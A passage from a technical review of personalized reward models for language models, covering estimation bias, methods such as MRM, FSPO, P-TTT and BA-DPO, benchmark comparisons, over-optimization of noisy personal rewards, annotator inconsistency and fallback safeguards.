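This adjustment depends on a user's weights but not directly on how many judgments produced them. Two users with the same balanced weights get the same adjustment, even if one user's weights are known exactly and the other's are only a guess. VRF therefore lacks random-effects estimation's averaging over what is unknown about a user, and the consistency of random effects does not carry over to it. Still, removing the adjustment lowered VRF's accuracy on PRISM from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the 60.1% of a pooled Bradley-Terry model.

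### A learned starting point

Meta-learning trains a model to adapt well from a few examples. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reward models in a method called meta reward modeling (MRM). MRM splits each training user's judgments into a support set (10%) and a query set (the rest). The user's weights start at a shared value and take one gradient step on the support set. The adapted weights then predict the query judgments, and the prediction errors are used to update both the starting value and the features. Users with large errors count for more in this update. A new user needs only the gradient step on their own judgments.

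The query judgments are not used to set the weights, so the features cannot lower the loss by helping each user's weights memorize a few judgments. But the adapted weights still contain error, which can bias the features in the opposite direction.

Suppose that after adaptation a user's true taste still varies around its estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The best prediction of the user's next choice averages over this uncertainty, which is roughly the same as dividing the log-odds by √(1 + π/8), or 1.18. A model that uses only the point estimate can approximate this average by lowering the shared coefficient, so a true β of 1 would be estimated at about 0.85, whereas joint training gave 2 in the letter example. For users with equally short records, 0.85 predicts choices better than the true value does, but it is too low for someone who has given hundreds of judgments.

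MRM also shrinks users' weights heavily toward the starting point. On PRISM, it used two features, one adaptation step and a learning rate of 0.001, so a user's weights barely move unless the features have a very large scale. This protects against noise but limits how personal the reward can be.

### Judgments as context

A language model can also take a user's judgments directly as input. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) puts several of a user's earlier choices into the prompt and trains the model to favour the response that the same user chose in a held-out comparison. Optionally, the model first writes a description of the user and uses it when answering. Other language models generated the training data, which consist of over a million preferences of synthetic users.

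FSPO has no parameters for individual users. In principle, the model learns to average over all the training users who could have made the choices in the prompt. The synthetic population therefore plays the same role as the assumed distribution in random-effects estimation. If real people combine tastes in ways that the synthetic users do not, the averages will be wrong, and generating more synthetic users of the same kind will not correct them.

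Singh and colleagues describe N choices as an N-bit representation that can distinguish up to 2^N kinds of user, so eight choices could distinguish 256. This assumes that users choose with perfect consistency. If a user picks the response with the higher reward 73% of the time, each choice carries at most 0.16 bits about that user. Eight choices then carry at most 1.3 bits, which is enough to distinguish two equally common kinds of user but not three.

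Models that receive a user's judgments as context may also fail to use the choices in them. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models with such context, then swapped its "chosen" and "rejected" labels to describe a user with the opposite tastes. Only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed. The models did use the context in some way, since on one dataset it raised a small Qwen model's training accuracy from 48% to 97%, although accuracy on test pairs was only 53%.

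A possible explanation is that the network recognizes a training user from the topics in the context and stores that user's choices in its shared parameters, θ. θ would then contain the incidental parameters again. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar, mentioning shortcuts such as previously asked questions. Their models had 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave better.

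Their own method, P-TTT, writes the judgments into the network through a fixed formula. For some of the network's weight matrices, it computes

W_u = W₀ + η · v · Σ (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

Here W₀ is the shared matrix, and k⁺ and k⁻ are the network's activations at the end of the chosen and rejected responses. The vector v is a direction that the model associates with higher reward, η is a step size, and the sum runs over the user's judgments. Reversing every label flips the sign of the sum. When Wang and colleagues reversed the labels, 78% of predictions changed.

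Since the formula does not search for a best fit, separation cannot make W_u infinite. But a choice that the shared model would have predicted with 95% confidence changes the matrix as much as a surprising one with the same activations, whereas in logistic regression the surprising choice would have more influence. If the judgments agree, the total change also grows in proportion to their number. A step size that works for short records could therefore be too large for long ones, unless the shared network has learned to compensate.

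### One free parameter per annotator

BA-DPO, a variant of direct preference optimization, is useful for seeing what free parameters do, because it has only one per person. Ferrara and colleagues want to keep a language model from absorbing its annotators' bias toward some attribute of a response, such as length. The developer names the attribute in advance. Let d be 1 for a response that has it and 0 for one that does not. The probability that annotator u prefers response y₁ to y₂ is

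σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + b_u(d₁ − d₂)),

where b_u is the annotator's bias and r is the reward that the language model learns. If both responses are long, the bias cancels and the comparison trains the reward as usual. If an annotator with a strong bias toward length picks the longer response, the bias explains part of the choice and the reward changes less. It changes more when that annotator picks the shorter one.

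The votes determine how annotators' biases differ but not their average bias. Adding 1 to the reward of every long response and subtracting 1 from every b_u leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we cannot learn from any number of votes whether long responses are better or all annotators share a bias toward them. Even the differences can be determined only if annotators judge some of the same comparisons. Ferrara and colleagues link two annotators if they both judged a comparison in which only one response has the attribute, and a chain of these links has to connect all the annotators.

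The developer has to choose the average, and the choice has large effects. With a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting model, shifting an amount c from the biases into the reward multiplies the odds of a long response by e^(c/λ), or about 7.4 when c = 1 and λ = 0.5. By default, BA-DPO leaves the attribute about as common as it was in the starting model, but a developer can set a target rate instead, such as one half.

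For a fixed reward, b_u diverges if the annotator picked the response with the attribute in every comparison where only one response had it. This is separation with K = 1. If the annotator never picked the response with the attribute in those comparisons, b_u would diverge in the other direction.

Training can also go wrong when nothing diverges. Let g_u be the slope of the training objective with respect to b_u, and let g be the sum of these slopes over U annotators. With step size η, plain gradient descent moves each b_u by ηg_u, so their average moves by ηg/U. If the developer instead writes b_u as a shared mean plus a personal deviation, every relevant vote updates the shared mean, which moves by ηg. The version without a shared mean therefore learns the average bias U times more slowly, or 227 times more slowly for the annotators in MultiPref. Both versions can express the same biases,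 but the slower learning matters because the average bias is what has to be removed from the language model.

This slowness is separate from the incidental parameter problem and would occur even with unlimited votes from each person. With one parameter and about 136 judgments per annotator, K/n is below 0.01, so incidental bias is probably small in MultiPref. But only comparisons in which the attribute differs help estimate b_u, so the effective ratio is somewhat higher.

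To test BA-DPO on known biases, Ferrara and colleagues signed responses with first names that suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators favoured certain names by an average of about 1 in log-odds. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of a favoured name from 0.5 to 0.96, and BA-DPO removed 81–95% of that shift. On MultiPref, which has real annotators, BA-DPO removed about half of the increase in response length that DPO causes. These results held for models with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, with no loss in judged quality. However, BA-DPO only works on attributes that the developer thinks of. When the researchers declared just one of the two planted attributes, the model kept its bias on the other, and BA-DPO removed only part of the bias on the declared one.

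### Are a few examples enough?

Developers can reasonably argue that current personalized reward models avoid the problem. Once the features are fixed, each new user adds only K unknowns, which can be fitted by logistic regression, a fast and well-understood method. Ranking two responses also often requires only the direction of a user's taste, which is easier to estimate from a few judgments than its strength.

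The experiments support this case when tastes are simple or consistent. Barreto and colleagues simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 features and always picked the response with the higher score. With ten judgments from each of 500 new raters, the Barreto model predicted about 70% of choices correctly, while two older commercial language models given the same examples were near chance. PAL, the model from Chen and colleagues, needed 20 judgments per new user to match its accuracy on training users. The dataset in that test has two groups of users, one that always prefers longer summaries and one that always prefers shorter ones, so PAL only has to identify each new user's group.

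The table gives accuracy for new users in several such tests. The pooled models are Bradley-Terry reward models, except in the second row, where the baseline is ordinary DPO.

| Judgments per new user | Data | Method | Personalized | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | PersonalLLM, simulated users with very diverse tastes | LoRe | 93.3% | 86.4% |
| 10 | Reddit summaries, choices determined by length | PAL | 91.6% | 55.4% |
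| 50 | Reddit summaries, real annotators, tests by Bose and colleagues | LoRe | 66.2–66.7% | 60.0–64.3% |
| 50 | Reddit summaries, real annotators, tests by Cai and colleagues | LoRe | 68.6–68.8% | 67.8–68.2% |

The gains are much smaller for real people. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) points out that simulated users are perfectly consistent, while the consistency of human choices is probably at most 0.9. A few judgments from a simulated user therefore contain more information than the same number from a person.

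PRISM is the hardest common test, with real users and short records. Three papers ran several of the same methods on it, and their overall accuracies disagree:

| Method | LoRe paper | MRM paper | VRF paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 62.5% | 64.4% | 60.1% |
| VPL | 61.4% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 64.9% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| MRM | – | 64.9–65.3% | – |
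| VRF | – | – | 61.8% |

LoRe's 8.5-point advantage over the pooled model disappeared when other researchers ran LoRe. In every column, the paper's own method has the best result, which may partly reflect how carefully each team tuned the methods. The remaining gains over a pooled model range from 0.5 to 1.7 points. The larger MRM figure comes from a newer base model, so 0.5 is the fairer comparison for that method. VRF beat PAL for new users at every record length from one to nine judgments. Its lead was 1.9 points with a single judgment, where its population distribution should help most.

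The strongest evidence from real people comes from FSPO. In a controlled study of open-ended questions, people preferred its answers to an unpersonalized model's in 70% of comparisons, while the figure for synthetic users was 87%. This suggests that a few well-chosen questions can reveal something useful about a person, even if the choices in PRISM mostly do not.

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on datasets that each had 53,000 to 333,000 samples from only five to eight users, some of them simulated. Where users strongly disagreed, the methods differed in accuracy by up to 36%. A separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline, and methods that also learned from other users improved on it by at most 6%. For new users, the researchers tested records of 30, 100 and 300 pairs, and meta-learning adapted best. Even the shortest record is far longer than the about four judgments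 per user that Bose and colleagues had from PRISM, so the comparison provides little evidence about users with a handful of judgments.

Personalization also reduced accuracy on safety and reasoning benchmarks by up to 20%. Each training user had supplied thousands of judgments, so sparse data is unlikely to be the main cause. Training a reward model on one person's preferences can apparently make it worse at identifying good answers in general, and collecting more judgments from that person may not fix this.

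### What held-out accuracy can show

Accuracy on new choices is good evidence that personal weights are useful, especially if a user's own weights predict better than another user's, but it is poor evidence about bias because it depends only on which response gets the higher reward.

In the letter example, the fixed-effects fit predicted an 88% chance that users who are indifferent to formality would pick the clearer letter to the bank, when the true chance was 73%. The biased and the true model predict the same choice, so their accuracy is identical. But their log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actual choice, differs. It averages 0.665 for the biased model, 0.582 for the true model and 0.693 for a coin toss. The bias therefore eliminates about three quarters of the true model's improvement over a coin toss.

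Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, is more informative. On PRISM, VRF reduced the average calibration error from 0.084 for the pooled model to 0.027. On Reddit summaries with 150 judgments per training user, VRF made no clear difference (0.122 versus 0.116). Neither result isolates incidental bias, because a pooled model has no user parameters, so its miscalibration must have other causes. Comparing VRF with LoRe or another jointly trained model would be a better test.

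Low accuracy is just as hard to interpret. The highest score on the benchmark Personalized RewardBench was 75.94% at publication, but that number alone cannot show whether the remaining errors come from noisy choices, missing features or biased ones. Low accuracy for the worst-served users can also arise by chance. Cai and colleagues report that MRM was right only 37.9% of the time for the worst tenth of PRISM users. If the model had a true accuracy of 65% for every user and each had ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37%.

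A more direct test would vary the number of judgments per user while keeping the total number fixed. A developer could train the features once on all users with half of each record, and once on half of the users with their full records. They would then freeze both sets of features, fit the same new users with each set, and compare the log loss. Random error should be similar in both cases, but if n is large enough for the 1/n approximation, the incidental bias should be about twice as large with the shorter records. The existing comparisons of 100 with 150 judgments per training user cannot separate the two kinds of error, because the longer records also increase the total number of judgments.

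## How far can a reward fitted to a few judgments be trusted to steer a model?

An error in a reward estimate matters more once a system uses the estimate to choose what to write. The system looks for the response with the highest estimated reward, which tends to be one whose reward it has overestimated.

### Why the chosen response disappoints

Suppose a system can send each user either a standard response or an alternative. The gain is the reward of the alternative minus that of the standard response, in log-odds. Across users, the true gain has mean 0 and variance 1. Each user has given two judgments, so the estimated gain has a sampling variance of about 2 and the shrinkage weight ω is 1/3.

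Among users whose estimated gain is 3, the true gain averages only 1. The estimates are unbiased, but strong tastes are rare, so an estimate of 3 usually comes from a moderate taste and an upward error. If tastes and errors are normally distributed, the alternative is worse for 11% of these users. The group as a whole would choose it about 71% of the time, compared with the 95% expected from a true gain of 3.

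The error does not average out when each user has more weights. Suppose each user has K weights, measured as deviations from the population mean, with variance τ² between users and sampling variance V. Suppose also that the system changes each feature of the response in proportion to its estimated weight. The average predicted gain is then proportional to K(τ² + V) and the average true gain to Kτ², so the predicted gain is 1/ω times the true gain for any K, or 3 times in this example.

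Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate turns out worse than estimated on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 with three options and about 1.8 with 16. If the true values of three options are one unit apart, a decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the highest estimate is still too high by an average of 0.54 (Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of the original 0.22). The overestimate grows more slowly with the number of options when they are responses with similar features, because their errors are similar too.

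### When shrinkage removes the curse

Smith and Winkler propose replacing each estimate with its posterior mean, the average true value given the data and a prior distribution. If the prior is right, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean causes no disappointment on average, because the expected value of every option, including the chosen one, equals its estimate. In the example, this shrinks the estimate from 3 to 1.

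Shrinkage can also change which response the system picks. Suppose the population prefers the standard response by 1.5, and one user's judgments suggest a deviation of 3 toward the alternative. Without shrinkage, the system picks the alternative by a margin of 1.5. If shrinkage reduces the deviation to 1, the system picks the standard response by 0.5.

The guarantee fails if the prior is wrong. If the variance between users is 0.25 instead of 1, ω should be 1/9, and users with an estimate of 3 have an average true gain of 0.33, not 1. A prior that is right for the whole population can still be wrong for a group within it. In a small group whose gains average −1 with a variance of 1, members with an estimate of 3 also have an average true gain of only 0.33.

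*Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) gives each online experiment its own shrinkage factor. Giving each user their own factor could protect users with unusual tastes, but two or three judgments contain little information about how much to shrink a particular user's estimate.

### Stronger optimization makes errors worse

Under ideal training with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting model, overestimating a response's reward by 1 multiplies the odds of that response by e^(1/λ), which is 7.4 when λ = 0.5 and 55 when λ = 0.25. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also finds that the effect of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. When ω = 1/3, training on unshrunk deviations has the same effect as training on shrunken deviations with a penalty one third as strong.

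Liu and colleagues point out that optimization can also favour responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, and that the reward for these responses may be far too high even if it fits the recorded choices well. *T-POP* (2025) learns a user's preferences online and applies them as the model generates text. It worked best with a reward weight of about 1, and larger weights reduced coherence and quality.

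*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) argues that even with an accurate reward model for every user, some users' rewards are much harder to optimize than others', which can leave minorities underserved again.

### Experiments with personal rewards

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of over-optimization. Rezk and colleagues steered a language model by adding a multiple of the user's estimated reward to the log probability of each possible next word or word fragment. The model wrote titles for researchers' abstracts, which they compared with the researchers' own titles. They also checked whether each reward model scored the title it had guided higher than an unguided one. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model, with ROUGE-1 measuring word overlap with the real title on a scale from 0 to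 100.

| Method | Reward model prefers its own guided title | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 96.3% | 41.1 |
| VPL | 48.4% | 37.6 |
| Retrieved examples of the user's choices, no reward model | – | 48.9 |

The alternating version of LoRe gave its own titles the higher score 96% of the time, although on average they were less like the user's than unguided titles. Its ROUGE-1 score varied widely between training runs, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The pooled reward gave its own titles the higher score even more often, with almost no real improvement, so personalization is not the only cause of the mismatch. New users had about 49 judgments each, so the experiment does not show how much worse the problem becomes with five.

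Accuracy on recorded choices is a weak guide to how well a reward model steers. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ranked six reward models in *Personalized RewardBench*, first by accuracy on their benchmark and then by the quality of the responses each model led to. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses, and 0.37 after reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues call the benchmark a faithful predictor, partly because earlier benchmarks did worse. But with six models, correlations this small could easily arise by chance.

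### What can be checked for one user?

If a platform sets aside ten of a user's judgments and the model predicts seven of them correctly, the measured accuracy is 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 · 0.3/10), or about 14 points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 40% to 89%, and a model that guesses at random gets at least seven right 17% of the time. Holding out ten judgments also leaves few for fitting the model when PRISM has an average of only 19 preference pairs per person.

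It is even harder to tell whether the personal reward is better than the population reward for this user, because only pairs on which the two disagree are informative. If they disagree on 20% of pairs and the personal reward is 3 percentage points more accurate, the user would have to judge nearly 900 held-out pairs for the difference to reach two standard errors.

Averages over users are much easier to validate. With ten held-out judgments from each of 1,000 users, the standard error of the average accuracy is about half a percentage point. Ma and colleagues have 767 to 1,074 pairs in each subject area, enough for intervals of about ±3 points, although each user contributes only one query. But an average doesn't show which users benefit. When Raj corrected for differences in users' rating scales, average log loss on held-out pairs improved by 5.7%, while the median change was near zero.

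A developer can also estimate how much accuracy varies between users. If everyone's true accuracy were 70%, accuracies measured on ten judgments per user would have a standard deviation of 14.5 points. If the observed standard deviation is 17.5 points, the true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 10 points, and roughly 2% of users are below 50%. The developer can't tell from the measured accuracies which users these are, since someone measured at 40% would have an expected true accuracy of about 60%.

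A developer could test for the optimizer's curse by showing users the system's selected response beside the standard one and grouping the results by predicted gain. If the predictions are accurate, users with a predicted 95% chance of choosing the selected response will choose it about 95% of the time. This test can validate the predictions for a group of users with the same estimate, but it cannot show that the selected response is better for any one of them.

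### Do the judgments measure stable preferences?

The calculations so far assume that each user has stable preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for pairs of very similar items scored by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) were inconsistent. The paper also reports that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. Both figures can be right only if annotators with many pairs were far more consistent than the rest.

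In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, response and model were identical, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers judged that 25 of these cases involved no real preference. For example, one person scored the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, they judged that people had constructed their preferences on the spot, as with scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four looked like mistakes in doing the task, and only one like a genuine but unsettled preference. Because the researchers examined only inconsistent cases, these figures do not show what share of all PRISM judgments is meaningless.

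Ghafouri and colleagues compared harm ratings from PluriHarms for prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The ratings differed by at most 15 points in 71% of the 281 comparisons and by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor.

The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Part of this difference could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model. Screening people in advance would be difficult, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits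 explained almost none of the inconsistency.

Choices may be more stable than scores, since a change in how generously someone rates cancels out when they compare two responses. But temporary preferences are still a problem for shrinkage. If all of a user's judgments come from one session, they may agree partly because of a mood or interpretation that lasted only for that session. Suppose half of the variance between users in the earlier example is temporary. An estimated gain of 3 then predicts a lasting gain of 0.5, not 1, and nobody could detect the difference using judgments from a single session.

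### Careless users and weak preferences

A user who picks at random and a user who cares little about the difference can produce the same record. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, try to identify careless users by showing everyone responses from two models, one stronger than the other. They assume that user u picks the stronger model's response with probability

1/2 + η_u(μ − 1/2),

where μ is the probability for a fully attentive user and η_u is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating its distribution across users. The platform then keeps only the judgments of attentive users.

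The choices alone cannot determine both μ and the user's attentiveness. The probability is 0.6 if μ is 0.6 and the user is fully attentive, but also if μ is 1 and the user's attentiveness is only 0.2. Cai and Li therefore assume in their main analysis that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few tens of expert judgments. With 50 such judgments and a true μ of 0.7, the standard error is about 6 points, which is large compared with the 20-point difference between μ and the 0.5 of a coin toss.

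Ten judgments per user are few for telling attentive users from those who choose at random. If fully attentive users pick the stronger model with probability μ = 0.7, a rule that keeps anyone who picks it at least six times would reject 15% of them and keep 38% of the users who choose at random. The proof that the estimates converge also requires both the number of users and the number of judgments per user to grow.

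Assuming a common μ suits personalization poorly, because users with different tastes should prefer the stronger model at different rates. A careful user who likes the weaker model's style looks careless, so the filter would discard the judgments that personalization needs. Including some pairs with one obviously bad response could help. A careful user with weak style preferences should still reject the bad response, whereas someone who picks at random has a 97% chance of choosing one at least once in five such pairs. Cai and Li consider such test questions unsuitable for ordinary chat, where the platform does not control what users ask.

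### Comparing the safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to use the population reward when a user's own estimate is too uncertain. Rezk and colleagues did not test a rule that switches between the two, but their results provide some support for it. On the full PRISM test set, the population reward correctly predicted 64.5% of new users' choices, compared with 49–63% for the personal reward models.

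Suppose the system in the earlier example uses the alternative only when it is at least 90% likely to be better for the user. The alternative is better for half of all users, but only about 3.5% would receive it with two judgments per user, and about 28% with 20 judgments. A strict fallback rule therefore prevents most mistakes by giving up most of the personalization.

Such a rule also needs a reliable measure of uncertainty. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a reward model that takes up to 16 example choices and outputs a preference probability and a confidence score. Using more examples raised its accuracy on RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, from 60.5% to 70.8%. A training penalty keeps its predictions away from certainty. With a penalty weight of 1, the ideal probability for the chosen response is 67% after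 one example and 94% after 16. But the ideal confidence score depends only on the number of examples and the developer's settings, so a model that reached this ideal would give the same confidence score after 16 careless choices as after 16 careful ones.

Asking better questions reduces the uncertainty itself. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, select comparisons that maximize the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, a rule known as D-optimal design. Suppose Ana has judged four pairs that differ by one unit in brevity and not at all in formality, and the model predicts 50% for every choice. Her answers provide one unit of information about brevity and none about formality, so the determinant is zero. A fifth pair like these leaves it at zero, but a pair that differs by one unit in formality alone raises it to 0.25. Choosing the question with the least predictable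 answer would not favor either pair, because the model predicts 50% for both.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two datasets with three language models. D-optimal design and a version of it that accounts for past data performed best. The researchers trained pooled reward models, so the benefit for individual users is an extrapolation.

Choosing what users judge also helps when their tastes are related to what they ask. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) argue for targeted data collection and give the example of medical experts, who ask specialized questions and also prefer technical answers. A platform could, for instance, ask experts and non-experts to judge the same kinds of pairs.

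Active questioning can conflict with a cautious fallback rule. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated value, so the system tries options whose value is still uncertain. This exploration helps the system learn but carries risk, which a system could limit by exploring only when the user sees two responses and can choose between them.

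A third safeguard is to personalize only a few traits, such as length and tone, and keep the population's weights for accuracy and safety. Fitting fewer personal weights also reduces noise. With 19 judgments, the smallest possible standard error of a typical prediction falls from 1.3 to 0.65 log-odds when the number of personal weights drops from eight to two. Dong and colleagues measured drops on safety benchmarks, and the harm ratings in PluriHarms were unstable, so the case for protecting safety is strong.

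Personal taste is difficult to separate from general quality in practice. Ma and colleagues built pairs of responses that were meant to differ only in how well they met a user's personal criteria. Human annotators still gave the preferred responses higher scores for factuality (4.94–4.99 out of 5, compared with 4.55–4.72) and for helpfulness. A weight that appears to measure personal taste could therefore affect accuracy too. Freezing the safety weights requires features that measure safety and little else, and learned features may not meet that requirement.

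Developers could also report an interval with each estimate. For the user with an estimated gain of 3, the posterior interval runs from −0.6 to 2.6 log-odds, or a 35% to 93% chance of preferring the alternative. Such an interval shows how uncertain the estimate is, and a developer can check across many users whether the intervals contain the truth as often as they should. However, the interval's width depends on the prior, and the interval protects the user only if the system acts on it, for example by falling back when it includes zero.

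### When rough personalization is worth it

A noisy estimate can still improve responses on average. In the earlier example, suppose the system sends the alternative to everyone with a positive estimated gain. With two judgments per user, 30% of all users get the response they like less. But the average gain is 0.23 log-odds per user, or 58% of the 0.40 possible with perfect knowledge, because most mistakes affect users who barely prefer one response to the other.

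Such mistakes do little harm if the trait is length or tone and the user can ask for another version. Under this rule, personalization improves the average outcome unless a loss matters more than 3.7 times as much as a gain of the same size. A ratio that high seems unlikely for a casual letter, but it could easily be much higher for medical advice.

Some experiments also show useful gains. When Rezk and colleagues tested LoRe on summaries for which users had simple style preferences, the guided model favoured the user's chosen response about 81% of the time, compared with about 60% under a pooled reward. However, each new user had provided 100 judgments. In the experiment with titles, the 7-billion-parameter model did better with a few relevant examples of the user's past choices in its prompt than with any reward model. Adding these examples did not improve ROUGE-1 for the smallest model,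 which had 0.5 billion parameters.

The value of rough personalization also depends on how much users disagree. If the population prefers the standard response by 1.5 log-odds instead of being evenly divided, two judgments per user give only about 3% of the gain that perfect knowledge would. A platform with very few judgments per user would therefore benefit most from personalizing traits on which its users are closely split.
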